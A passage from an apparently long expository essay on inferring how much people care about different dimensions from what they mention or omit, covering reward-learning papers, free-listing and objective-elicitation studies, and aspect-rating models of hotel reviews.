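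A hotel review fits less well because the stay is over, and complaining about the bathroom won't improve it. The analyst has to guess what the guest hoped to achieve, perhaps to warn other travellers or to thank the receptionist.

Several later papers build on the framework to combine different types of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types in ten environments, mostly walking robots and road traffic. Agents generally performed best when trained on descriptions, which score a whole group of similar situations, or on comparisons between descriptions. Descriptions were also less affected by errors than ratings or ordinary comparisons were. Averaging all six types matched the best single type in one environment, but did no better than the average type in another. The researchers generated all the feedback in bulk from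 a known reward function. Nobody chose what to describe, so the descriptions are more like answers to a questionnaire than voluntary comments.

*MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate probability formula for each, and it can include any other type of feedback for which someone can write a formula. An analyst could therefore add mentions, using something like the mention model, and learn from guests' ratings and comments together. The hard part would be deciding which unwritten comments count as options, because a hotel guest can write anything at all. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the choice sets in Jeon's framework can be very large or even infinite, and treats feedback as rankings instead.

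*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the original formula, applying it from the teacher's side to select the environments and feedback that would be most informative to a learner. Hotel guests don't choose what to write about with the aim of informing a learner.

### Treating silence as irrelevance

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, made bolder use of what people leave out. When someone picks one of two mushrooms, a learner can't tell whether colour, shape or something else decided it. So the researchers also ask which features were important ("feature" is the usual word in machine learning for a dimension), and assume that any the person doesn't name are irrelevant. The procedure has five steps:

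1. Show the person two items and ask which is better.
2. Ask the person to say in words what was important to the decision.
3. Mark every dimension the person didn't mention as irrelevant.
4. Copy the pair and swap the two items' values on the irrelevant dimensions, once for each possible combination of those dimensions.
5. Label each new pair with the person's original preference, and train the reward model on the new pairs as well as the old one.

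The mushrooms had six dimensions: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. If someone mentions only colour and shape, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to swap one or more of the other four, so a single answer can become 16 training examples, counting the original. In the full method, people also compare the two items on individual dimensions, such as by saying which colour they prefer.

The first test used simulated people who cared about one, three or all six dimensions, answered every question perfectly and named exactly the dimensions that mattered to them. The full method learned to pick out the best mushrooms from the fewest examples, and overall comparisons alone did worst. Adding only the swaps or only the comparisons on individual dimensions also helped, but less than adding both. The advantage was greatest when few dimensions mattered, which makes sense because a person who names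 all six leaves nothing to swap. But the simulated people never left out a dimension they cared about, so the method could safely treat any unmentioned dimension as irrelevant.

The second test used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study by Lin and colleagues. Each flight had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned such descriptions into lists of relevant features, and across 20 reward functions the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone. This is better evidence, because real people's descriptions can be vague or incomplete. Still, the people were describing reward functions that the researchers had given them, not their own tastes.

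The same limitation affects the user study, in which 36 people from an online recruitment site each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. One group of 12 made only overall comparisons, another also compared individual dimensions, and the third did both and explained their choices. Everyone received reward functions that gave the worth of each feature, and learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from them. The full method again did best, especially when few dimensions mattered. The group that gave explanations did not find it significantly harder to describe their preferences than the group that made only overall comparisons, but with 12 people per group, only a large difference would be detectable.

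With the scoring rule in front of them, participants could look up which dimensions mattered. The study therefore shows that people can report a known rule well enough to train a model, but not whether people who judge by their own taste mention everything that influenced them. Participants also had no expectations for a mushroom to exceed or disappoint, and no dimension was harder to judge than another.

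### When silence misleads

Step 4 can treat an unmentioned dimension as irrelevant in general, so the new pairs can have any value on it. Or it can treat the dimension as irrelevant only in this comparison, so the new pairs use only values from the original two items. Peng and colleagues chose the second version as more cautious and left comparing the two versions to future work.

The earlier hotel table shows why caution is sensible. Hotels A and B both scored 8 for cleanliness, and the guest praised only A's staff and location. The bolder version could create a pair in which A scores 4 for cleanliness and wrongly record that the guest still prefers A, when a drop that large would make the guest prefer B. The cautious version swaps an 8 for an 8, so the pair stays the same.

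The cautious version can go wrong when the hotels differ on the unmentioned dimension. Suppose Hotel C has the same location as A but scores 6 for both cleanliness and staff. A leads by 1.9 points, with 1.0 from cleanliness and 0.9 from staff. If the guest mentions only the staff, the procedure swaps the cleanliness scores and keeps the label "prefers A", although the guest would now prefer C by 0.1. Under the additive model, a swap produces a false label whenever the swapped dimensions account for more than half of the lead. The label will usually stay correct if guests name their main reasons.

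Correct labels can still lead the model to the wrong weight. The original pair and its swapped copy have the same label but opposite differences in cleanliness, so the cleanliness weight that best fits the two together is exactly zero, however much the guest cares about cleanliness. Unless the guest's answers to other comparisons raise the weight, the model treats cleanliness as irrelevant in general when it was irrelevant only in this comparison.

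How much can be inferred from silence also depends on deviation. In the mention model, a guest who gives cleanliness a weight of 0.5 says nothing about a room that was nearly as expected (deviation 0.2) 65% of the time. A guest who gives it no weight says nothing 73% of the time. Silence is only 1.1 times as likely from the indifferent guest, so it is hardly evidence of indifference. If the room was far dirtier than expected (deviation 1), the first guest says nothing 27% of the time and the indifferent guest still 73%, so silence is 2.7 times as likely from the indifferent guest.

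McCartt and Wells's survey of drivers suggests how often the assumption can fail with real people. At least 82% of the drivers who didn't name safety unprompted must have considered it very important, because far more drivers called it very important than had named it. The assumption should hold more often for a question about two particular items, like the one Peng and colleagues ask, because that question is about what decided one choice rather than what matters in general.

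Later methods have been less drastic. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" to teach a robot to hand over a mug. A language model read each instruction and listed the relevant parts of the scene. One method then deleted everything else from the reward model's input. Another kept the full input but penalised the reward model for responding to the supposedly irrelevant parts.

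With perfect lists, deletion and the penalty both beat a method that used the instruction without a list. With the language model's lists, deletion did poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated, probably because no amount of data can restore a relevant part that the list left out. The penalty worked well with either kind of list. When instructions were as vague as "Stay away", the language model's lists left out 9% of the relevant parts, which deletion would have removed permanently.

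Minjune Hwang and colleagues, who generated the artificial explanations described earlier, compared a strict and a loose rule. Under the strict rule, two options must come out equal on everything the stated reason doesn't cover. Under the loose rule, the stated reason must account for more of the preference than everything else combined. This same condition keeps a swap from producing a false label.

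The strict rule did better when reasons varied little, and the loose rule did better when they varied more. In one test, the simulated person always preferred the larger cube, and size and colour were correlated during training but not afterwards. When the task was to pick up a cube, the strict rule predicted 82% of preferences correctly and the loose rule 63%. An adaptation of Peng and colleagues' comparisons on individual dimensions reached 62%, and a model without reasons 60%. In two other tasks, with four or five possible reasons each, the loose rule reached 79% and 90%, against 71% and 76% for the strict rule. Hotel guests have many possible reasons, so the loose rule looks like the better starting point for reviews.

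The strict rule also worked when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason. For the rest, the model learned from the preference alone and did not use the missing reason as evidence. Its accuracy on picking up a cube was 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on the same task without any reasons. The same approach would be reasonable for guests who leave a star rating but no text, though all of these results come from simulated people.

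Swapping also requires a way to change one dimension without changing the others. That's easy with simulated mushrooms, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard with text, since there is no simple way to exchange the toxicity of two answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a partial solution, in which a language model rewrites an answer to change one attribute. Other attributes can still change, since making an answer clearer may also change its length. The method therefore adds pairs labelled as ties, which train the reward model to ignore such side effects.

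### Asking about what people left out

An analyst who suspects that silence is misleading can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why this may be the only solution. In their model, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, and each dimension affects the demonstration through the product of its weight and the attention the person pays to it:

probability of a demonstration ∝ exp(sum over dimensions of attention × weight × level)

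If attention to a dimension is zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever its weight. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright, and we can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

Their robot finds dimensions that vary a lot between demonstrations, drops any that a language model labels irrelevant to the task, and tells the person which of the rest it is uncertain about. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people knew from the start that all four goals mattered, including keeping the cup away from the laptop. When the robot named the neglected goal, their new demonstrations improved what it learned by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst movement to the best. Without that prompt, new demonstrations made it worse by 0.018. Showing people how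 the robot currently moved didn't help either. The effects are small, but they suggest that people can know a goal matters and still fail to convey it until they are reminded of it.

A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with simple choices between two movements. The robot keeps its estimated weights for dimensions the person taught well and assumes weights near zero for those the language model labels irrelevant. For dimensions the person taught poorly, it makes no initial assumption about the weights and chooses questions that help estimate them. The swapping procedure, by contrast, would treat an unmentioned dimension as irrelevant.

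In simulations, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting point and naming the uncertain dimension helped, and each made the other more effective. However, the researchers told the robot which dimensions were poorly taught, which it would have to work out for itself in practice. Using a language model to judge relevance is another weak point, because it may rule out a person's unusual concerns in advance.

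Directing people's attention also has a drawback. The simulated people judged only by the dimension the robot named, so the robot quickly learned how they felt about that dimension but nothing about how it compared with the others. When only one dimension had been poorly taught, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined. One participant in the human study was unsure how much priority to give the named dimension over the rest. A hotel that asks a silent guest about cleanliness would have the same problem. It would learn how much weight the guest gives cleanliness only if the question made the guest trade it off against something else.

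## Asking open questions and counting the answers

A hotel can ask every guest an open question, such as "What matters to you in a hotel?", and count what they name, instead of waiting for comments. Marketing researchers call this *free elicitation*, or free listing. Everyone gets the same prompt, so guests' talkativeness should affect the results less than it does in unsolicited reviews. But guests still choose what to name, so we need to check whether the things they name most often, or first, are the ones that matter most to them.

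The researcher has to choose how to word the question, how many answers to invite, and how to sort and score them. Any of these choices can change which dimension ranks first.

### From question to score

"What matters to you in a hotel?" is about hotels in general, so it prompts people to say what is relevant to them. "Why did you choose this hotel?" implies a comparison with other hotels, so it should bring out determinance. Lindgren's students answered the second kind of question about fast-food chains, which may be why none mentioned cleanliness. "What should we improve?" prompts people to mention whatever has gone wrong.

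Opinion polls have a version of this problem. Pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and researchers have used the answers to measure which issues people care about. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in 2005 that the answers combine how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. Voters may care about the economy as much in a boom as in a recession, but in a boom they have less reason to call it a problem. In the mention model, the answers reflect weight multiplied by deviation, counting only bad deviations.

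The number of answers requested also matters. Suppose 100 hotel guests each have three dimensions in mind. For 40 of them, these are location, price and cleanliness, in that order. For 35 they are staff, price and cleanliness, and for the other 25 they are cleanliness, price and staff. The table shows how many guests name each dimension when asked for one, two or three.

| Dimension | One answer | Two answers | Three answers | Three answers, scored by position |
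|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Staff | 35 | 35 | 60 | 43 |
| Cleanliness | 25 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Price | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

Location falls from first place to last as the hotel asks for more answers, although no guest has changed their mind. Counting one answer per guest shows how many people put a dimension first, while counting three shows how many have it in mind at all. To estimate average weights, a researcher also needs to know how much less the third dimension matters to a guest than the first, which the lists don't show.

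The last column fills the gap with an assumption. It gives an earlier answer more credit, using the formula:

score = (number of answers − position + 1) / number of answers

A guest's first answer counts as 1, the second as 2/3 and the third as 1/3. This scoring is as arbitrary as the formulas that turn rankings into weights, and it assumes that people name the most important things first.

Hensley (2000), in *Order of elicited responses on a questionnaire*, tested that assumption on two groups of American college students, one of 88 and one of 329. Hensley compared the order of the students' answers on the questionnaire with how the students ranked the same answers by importance. About a third of the answers (32% and 31%) had the same place in both orders, and about two thirds (64% and 65%) were at most one place apart.

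How good that is depends on the length of the lists. If someone names seven things and then ranks them at random, 14% will land in the same place and 39% within one place of it, so the students did much better than chance. But if someone names only four, chance gives 25% and 63%, which is nearly what Hensley found. Order therefore seems to be some guide to importance, but probably not much of one in short lists. The match between the two orders also became erratic when students used more than seven categories. How involved the students were in the topic made no difference.

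Counting people also hides how strongly each one feels. If 5% of guests name step-free access, a hotel might rank it near the bottom, even though it may outweigh everything else for a guest in a wheelchair. A dimension that matters a lot to a few people can have the same average weight as one that matters slightly to everybody, but it will get far fewer mentions.

### Other ways of getting people to name dimensions

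Besides asking open questions, researchers can find out which dimensions people use by having them compare products. In the *repertory grid*, which comes from the psychologist George Kelly's work, a person looks at three products and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The researcher keeps replacing one product and asking again until the person has nothing new to say. In *hierarchical dichotomisation*, the person divides a set of products into two groups by similarity, explains the division, and then divides each group again in the same way.

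Brandt and Shook (2005), in *Attribute Elicitation*, compared both methods with free listing. On five Saturdays they set up a table at a farmers' market in Moscow, Idaho, and recruited 210 people to look at 12 brands of either toilet paper or paper towels. Everyone could handle the products, with and without their packaging. Each person then used one of the three methods, chosen at random. People doing free listing wrote down the attributes they felt were relevant to how they saw the products. These are some of the results for toilet paper:

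| Attribute | Free listing (37 people) | Dichotomisation (34 people) | Repertory grid (34 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| Softness | 41% | 56% | 56% |
| Rolls per package | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| Fragrance | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Size of roll | 22% | 62% | 71% |
| Colour | 16% | 38% | 44% |
| Decorations or prints | 3% | 24% | 35% |

Three quarters of the people doing free listing named price, but fewer than one in five of the others did. Only one person in the free-listing group named decorations. Apart from chance, the groups differed only in method, so a gap this large must come mainly from the method. People using the other two methods have to tell products apart, and roll size, colour and prints are easy to see on a table. People doing free listing say what is relevant, so they also draw on what they think about when they shop. If so, free listing measures something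 closer to relevance, while the other methods measure something closer to the "perceived difference" half of Myers and Alpert's determinance score.

The results for paper towels are less clear-cut. Price was again named more often in free lists (67%) than with the other methods, but 56% of people doing dichotomisation also named it, as did 33% of those using the grid. Decorations appeared in 39% of the free lists, not far below the 53% for each of the other methods. Brandt and Shook suggest that people may report whatever is most prominent in front of them, even if it's not very important to them. If so, free lists made in front of a display of patterned paper towels don't measure only relevance either.

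The attribute counts from dichotomisation and the grid correlated at about 0.8 for both products. The counts from free listing correlated with the other two at only 0.39 to 0.55. Brandt and Shook treat this as considerable agreement and conclude that the methods gather much of the same information. That seems fair for finding out which attributes exist. But 0.4 is poor agreement for ranking them by weight, and the most common answer for toilet paper changed from price to roll size between methods.

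Free listing was much faster, taking two minutes on average for toilet paper, compared with about four for the grid and more than five for dichotomisation. People gave about four attributes each on average with every method, so they didn't save time by saying less. They also found free listing less difficult than dichotomisation. Brandt and Shook modelled their study on one of meat products by Steenkamp and van Trijp, in which free listing was also faster and produced a higher proportion of abstract attributes. In Brandt and Shook's study, that proportion did not differ significantly between methods.

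The researcher still has to sort the answers into categories, and that choice also affects the results. Brandt and Shook combined words with the same meaning, such as "robust" and "durable", but kept "soft", "texture" and "rough feeling" apart. With those categories, roll size was the most common answer in the repertory grid, with 24 mentions to 19 for softness. Combining softness, texture and rough feeling into "how it feels" would give 35 mentions, well ahead of roll size. But only 34 people used the grid, so at least one person must have named two of the three. If each person counted only once, feel could have from 19 to 34 mentions, and roll size might still be the most common answer.

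A hotel faces the same choice when one guest writes "clean", another "no mould in the shower" and a third "fresh towels". Broad categories include more mentions, so a dimension can look important just because the researcher defined it broadly. More abstract categories are also harder to apply consistently. When two judges sorted the attributes in the paper study into physical characteristics, functional benefits and benefits to a person's image, they agreed on only 73% of them.

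### Whether people repeat their answers

We should expect a guest's answers to vary somewhat even if their weights are fixed, so naming location today and staff next month doesn't show that the guest has no settled weights. In the mention model, when all the dimensions were equally surprising and equally easy to judge, one guest had a 50% chance of mentioning cleanliness, 40% for location and 35% for staff. If that guest is asked twice and each answer is an independent draw, the two lists will match only 14% of the time. Half the time, the guest will name cleanliness on one occasion and leave it out on the other, even though it has the largest weight.

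Percentages for a large group are much steadier because these fluctuations average out. Small groups give less precise percentages. In the toilet paper study, 56% of the 34 people using the repertory grid named softness, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

Some instability may come from people making up an answer on the spot. *The low stability of brand-attribute associations* reports an experiment on which attributes people connect with which brands, run within a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. It found that standard market research methods can lead people to form temporary associations, which partly explains why their answers change from one survey to the next. An open question doesn't suggest any attributes, so it should be less prone to this problem. But a guest who has never thought about what matters in a hotel will still try to answer.

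Other measures of importance are not very stable either. Martin and Winteregg describe a 1984 study by Leigh, Mackay and Summers that twice measured how much weight people gave to product attributes. The two sets of weights correlated at 0.41 to 0.54 for several versions of conjoint analysis, and at 0.38 to 0.51 for stated weights. The overall product values calculated from these weights were far more stable, at 0.79 and 0.85, so a stable overall score doesn't show that the weights behind it are stable.

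### Comparisons with other weights

The study of cars and birth control that found so little agreement between measures of importance included an open question. *Assessing Attribute Importance* (Jaccard, Brinberg and Ackerman, 1986) compared it with direct importance ratings, conjoint analysis and three other methods. In paired comparisons, people said which of two attributes was more important. On an information display board, they chose which product information to look at. In the subjective probability method, they judged how likely they would be to choose a product if it had a given attribute.

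Six methods form 15 pairs, so comparing them on two products gives 30 correlations, 10 of which involve the open question. Martin and Winteregg report that only 4 of the 30 exceeded 0.50, and that the highest were between direct ratings and the subjective probability method. So at least seven of the open question's ten correlations must have been 0.50 or lower. But the other methods also agreed poorly with one another, so the study gives no reason to single out the open question as the faulty method.

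Random error can account for some of the disagreement. If two methods measure exactly the same thing, the highest correlation we should expect between them is:

highest correlation = √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

Reliability here means how consistent a method's results are with each other. If both methods had a reliability of 0.45, roughly what Leigh and colleagues found, we couldn't expect the correlation between them to exceed 0.45. Most of the figures from 1986 would then look less alarming. But Martin and Winteregg also describe a 1979 study by Heeler, Okechuku and Reid, which measured a different kind of reliability and found values between 0.71 and 0.81 for self-reports, conjoint analysis and the display board. With reliabilities like those, a correlation of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the methods measure different things. Neither study reports a reliability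 for open questions, so we can't tell how much of their poor results was due to noise.

Open questions have done better on the harder test of whether people's own words can predict what they choose. Consumers wrote an e-mail teaching an agent how to choose for them among mobile phones described on seven features, with incentives for both sides to get it right. The e-mails did as well as a standard statistical model of the kind used in conjoint analysis at predicting which phones people would consider.

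These e-mails contained much more than a list. A consumer who only names price hasn't said how much is too much, or whether a better camera would justify a higher price. Someone instructing an agent has to cover such things because the agent will act on the instructions, and they have a reason to mention requirements they would normally take for granted. A hotel guest asked what matters has no agent to instruct and no such incentive. So the result shows that people can put their preferences into words when they have an incentive to be thorough, but not that counting the words in a casual answer would predict nearly as well.

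The e-mails could also have predicted well without giving accurate weights. They predicted which phones people would consider, and a simple rule such as "nothing without a camera" can settle that for most phones without any information about the relative weight of the other features. Someone also has to turn each e-mail into rules that can be applied to phones, which brings back the problem of coding.

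### What people leave off their lists

A question with a list of answers can give very different results from an open one. In an experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. Many chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but few offered it in their own words. McCartt and Wells's survey found a similar gap for car safety, although drivers could call as many factors important as they liked.

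Such results don't show whether people forgot something they cared about or just agreed with what was in front of them. To examine what people leave out, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective relevant to a major decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those that matched something on their own list. Bond and colleagues called the remaining ticked objectives *recognised*, because the students had identified them as relevant only after seeing them.

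| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Decision | Choosing a business school | Choosing a business school | Choosing a summer internship |
| Relevant objectives students had listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Students who hadn't listed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | not measured |
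| Students who had missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | not measured |

In all three studies, students failed to list more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. Inexperience doesn't explain this, because the students in the first two studies had already chosen a business school and those in the third were looking for an internship.

Bond and colleagues also doubt that the students were lazy. If they had been, those who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most, but the correlation between the two counts in Study 1 was slightly positive (0.18, not significant). That argument isn't conclusive, because a conscientious student may both write a longer list and tick more boxes. Study 3 is more convincing, because students had a week to think about their internship objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people,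 and still missed more than half.

It's less clear that the missing objectives were "almost as important" as the listed ones, as Bond and colleagues put it. In Study 3, students rated the importance of recognised objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average and listed ones at 7.4. They weren't simply rating everything highly, because they gave only 2.9 to mentoring other employees, an objective nobody had mentioned that was included as a check. But importance ratings separate dimensions poorly, so a small gap in ratings may hide a larger gap in weights.

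Rankings force people to choose, and the rankings in Study 1 suggest that people tend to list the objectives that matter more to them. On average, students had listed 3.6 of their top five objectives, or 72%, compared with about half of all the objectives they considered relevant. However, they ranked the objectives right after checking which ones they had listed. They may have moved their own up the ranking to be consistent, or assumed that whatever they had thought of first must matter most.

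Study 2 dealt with this by waiting about a week before asking students to rank their top ten. This time 65% had listed their most important objective, barely more than the roughly 60% for the top ten as a whole. Listed objectives ranked slightly higher on average than unlisted ones, at 5.1 against 5.8, where 1 is the most important. A student's list therefore gave some indication of which objectives would make the top ten, but very little of how they would rank within it. The students in Study 2 were also on a different kind of course and wrote shorter lists, so the delay may not explain the whole change from Study 1.

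The true gaps may be larger than the table shows. Students were generous when matching their objectives with the master list. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" with "helps me make good networking contacts". Bond and colleagues accepted every match, which made the students' lists look more complete than they were.

These results show that people often forget things they care about, so a missing answer is weak evidence that they don't care. Peng and colleagues treated unmentioned dimensions as irrelevant. Doing that here would have discarded about half of what these students said mattered to them, though there is less to forget when the question is about a single choice.

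Pooling answers from many people partly solves the problem. In Study 2, a student had about a 46% chance of listing any given relevant objective. If 12 people all considered an objective relevant and each had that chance of listing it, the chance that none would list it is less than one in a thousand. Bond and colleagues describe a real case in which Keeney individually questioned 12 executives at Seagate, a disc drive manufacturer, to help set objectives for a new software company. As in the studies, their individual lists were incomplete. Pooling would still miss an objective that everyone finds hard to put into words, and it shows which dimensions a group uses but not how much weight each person gives them.

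Prompting also helps people list more objectives. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people listed more when given the names of categories of objectives, or when challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Neither prompt lowered the quality of the objectives. Showing examples, or issuing the challenge without the warning, helped less. But if a hotel names categories by asking guests to think about "the room, the people and the surroundings", it will get fuller answers and will also have partly decided what they talk about.

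Lists written by researchers also have gaps. In Study 1, students named an average of 1.8 objectives that did not match anything on the 28-item master list, about a quarter of everything they wrote down. One popular addition was the school's ranking, which the researchers had left out even after consulting former business students. The study would have missed it if students had only ticked items on the list. Most of the research on wood and paper products that Brandt and Shook reviewed ran the same risk, because it took its attributes from experts or earlier literature. Only four of the studies used free listing.

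A sensible compromise is to ask the open question first and then show a list that includes what other people have named, so that the list doesn't influence the open answers. The open answers show what came to mind, the list catches what people forgot, and a forced trade-off between the items can then measure how much weight people give each one. Comparing the open answers with the responses to the list also shows which dimensions people tend to leave out, which a researcher could use to correct counts from open questions alone.

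### Values in people's own words

Psychologists who study personal values, such as family, faith or achievement, usually measure them with questionnaires. These have the same weaknesses as importance ratings, since few people will say that honesty or family means little to them. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) note that scores from the most popular methods are only weakly related to everyday behaviour. They collected data on the language, values and behaviour of 767 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They then applied their findings to status updates from more than 130,000 Facebook users to study how values influence what people think and do.

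They conclude that questionnaires can't give an accurate picture of something as complex as a person's values. The argument for using people's own words is similar to the one for free listing. A questionnaire makes everybody consider the same abstract values, including some they hardly ever think about. Free text shows which values people bring up themselves and how they describe them, so it may better reflect the concerns that guide them day to day.

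Even if words predict behaviour better than questionnaires do, the words may not measure how much weight people give each value. Someone with a new baby will write a lot about family and spend a lot of time with family because of their circumstances, whatever weight they would give family if they faced a hard choice between it and work. When people describe their behaviour in writing, the match can also come from vocabulary, because a person who uses the word "church" in one text is likely to use it in another.

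Automatic scoring lets researchers study millions of texts this way, but it adds errors of its own. The simplest tools count words from a dictionary of terms related to each value. They would count both "I have never cared about money" and "money is everything to me" as references to wealth, though a human reader would see that the writers value it very differently. Status updates also have an audience, unlike answers to a researcher's question, and people may write about the values they want their friends to see.

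## Reading online reviews and optional ratings

An online review has an advantage over an answer to an open question because it usually comes with an overall score. An analyst can see which dimensions a hotel guest mentioned and also estimate how much the guest's opinion of each one affected the score. The drawback is that many guests never write a review, and those who do choose which topics to discuss and which optional ratings to fill in.

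### Counting mentions and checking their influence

Computer scientists who analyse reviews usually call a dimension an *aspect*, and many assume that people write most about what matters most to them. *Aspect-Aware Latent Factor Model* (2018), for example, estimates how important an aspect is to a user from how likely the user is to comment on it.

Yu, Zha and colleagues (2011), in *Aspect Ranking*, object that people can complain about something constantly without letting it affect their overall opinion. Their example is the iPhone 4. Reviewers often criticised its signal connection but might still rate the phone highly, while design and speed came up less often and usually mattered more. They propose a method that uses both frequency and influence:

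1. Extract the aspects from the reviews, using reviews with separate lists of pros and cons as a guide to which nouns are aspects.
2. Classify the opinion on each aspect as positive or negative.
3. Assume that the overall rating is a weighted sum of these opinions, plus some error.
4. Let the weights vary from review to review around an average for the product, and pull that average towards each aspect's share of all mentions.
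5. Find the weights that best explain the overall ratings, and average them over all the reviews.

The number φ sets the strength of the pull in step 4. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.001, so low that the shares of mentions should count for less than a single review when there are hundreds of reviews. They say that frequency also enters through the averaging in step 5, but the result is still much closer to derived weights than to an even blend of frequency and influence.

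The researchers tried the method on about 70,000 reviews of 11 products, which included cameras, laptops, music players and phones. Three volunteers read a sample of the reviews and rated each aspect as unimportant, ordinary or important. Each ranking method received a score of up to 1 for how well it put the important aspects at the top. For the top five aspects, the new method averaged 0.88 and ranking by simple frequency averaged 0.82. For the top ten and top fifteen, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

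Counting how often the opinion on an aspect agreed with the overall opinion did no better than frequency, also averaging 0.82. This is unsurprising because the count still favours common aspects. An aspect mentioned 1,000 times gets 500 points if half the mentions agree, while one mentioned 300 times gets only 300 even if they all agree.

In the iPhone 3GS rankings, the most frequent "aspect" was the word "phone", which the new method dropped from the top ten. Price and storage entered the top ten, although neither was among the ten most frequent aspects. These changes look sensible, but the volunteers were judging importance from the reviews, and nobody asked the reviewers. A volunteer who reads about the camera in many reviews may well conclude that it's important.

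Yu and colleagues also compared their iPhone ranking with a survey of 100 customers by the phone company China Unicom. The customers' four main concerns were the 3G network, usability, design and apps. All four were in the top ten of both the method's ranking and a ranking by frequency, so the survey gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

### Inferring weights from the words and the stars

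Yu and colleagues wanted one ranking per product. Wang, Lu and Zhai's slightly earlier method, in *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data* (2010), is more ambitious. It uses only a review's text and overall rating to infer how the reviewer would have rated each aspect and how much weight they gave it.

The first stage sorts sentences by aspect. The analyst supplies a few keywords for each aspect, such as "clean", "dirty", "maintain" and "smell" for cleanliness. The program assigns each sentence to the aspect with the most matching keywords. It then finds other words that are unusually common in each aspect's sentences and adds the top five to that aspect's keywords. It repeats these steps until the keyword lists stop changing or it has done ten rounds.

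The second stage assumes that the words determine the aspect ratings and that the aspect ratings determine the overall rating:

rating of aspect i = sum over words j of (value of word j for aspect i × share of word j in the text about aspect i)

overall rating = sum over aspects i of (weight of aspect i × rating of aspect i) + error

Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights in a review add up to 1. The values of words are the same for all reviewers, and the program learns them from the data. It learned, for instance, that "walk" and "beach" are good signs for a location, and that "ok" is a bad sign for a room.

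One overall rating can't determine several weights, because many combinations would fit it equally well. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that reviewers' weights vary around an average, and choose the weights for each review that minimise:

(overall rating − weighted sum)² / (2 × error variance) + ½ × (squared distance of the weights from the average)

The distance accounts for how much each weight usually varies and which weights tend to rise together. The program alternates between estimating each review's weights and updating the word values and averages until the fit stops improving.

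Suppose, for example, that a guest's words imply a rating of 2 for cleanliness and 5 for both staff and location, and that the average weights are equal. The table shows the weights if the program matches the overall rating exactly and moves them as little as possible from the average, treating all three as equally variable.

| Overall rating | Cleanliness | Staff | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
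| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a guest likes the staff and location but complains about cleanliness and gives three stars, the model puts a heavy weight on cleanliness. The guest may care a lot about cleanliness, but may also have disliked the street noise without mentioning it, or may never give more than three stars. The model would still put a heavy weight on cleanliness in those cases, because its error term absorbs only some of these other influences on the score.

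Wang and colleagues collected 235,793 TripAdvisor hotel reviews over a month in early 2009. TripAdvisor let reviewers rate seven aspects, so the researchers could compare the inferred ratings with real ones. Only 780 reviews, about one in 300, discussed all seven. For the main test, the researchers merged all the reviews of each hotel into one text, which gave 1,850 texts from 108,891 reviews. The accuracy figures therefore apply to hotels rather than individual guests.

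| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation between aspects of the same hotel | Correlation between hotels on the same aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.896 | 0.464 | 0.618 |
| Earlier method, local version | 0.588 | 0.136 | 0.783 |
| Earlier method, global version | 0.997 | 0.279 | 0.584 |
| Regression trained on overall ratings | 0.591 | 0.294 | 0.581 |
| Regression trained on real aspect ratings | 0.306 | 0.557 | 0.673 |

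The last method learned from the real aspect ratings, so it serves as a rough upper limit. Among the others, the new method was clearly the best at telling which aspects of a hotel guests liked more than others. Its average error was higher than that of two simpler methods, but this matters less than it seems. If the true ratings are 3, 4 and 5, guessing 4, 4 and 4 gives a smaller error than guessing 2, 3 and 4, but only the second guess gets the order right.

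Wang and colleagues tested the weights only indirectly, against hotel prices. They took hotels rated five stars for value in four cities and ranked them by how much weight reviewers gave value compared with location, rooms or service. If the weights are meaningful, guests who care most about value should stay in cheaper hotels. In Amsterdam, the ten hotels with the highest weight on value relative to location cost $191 on average, and the ten with the lowest cost $271. The hotels with the highest weight on value were cheaper in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except value against service in Barcelona.

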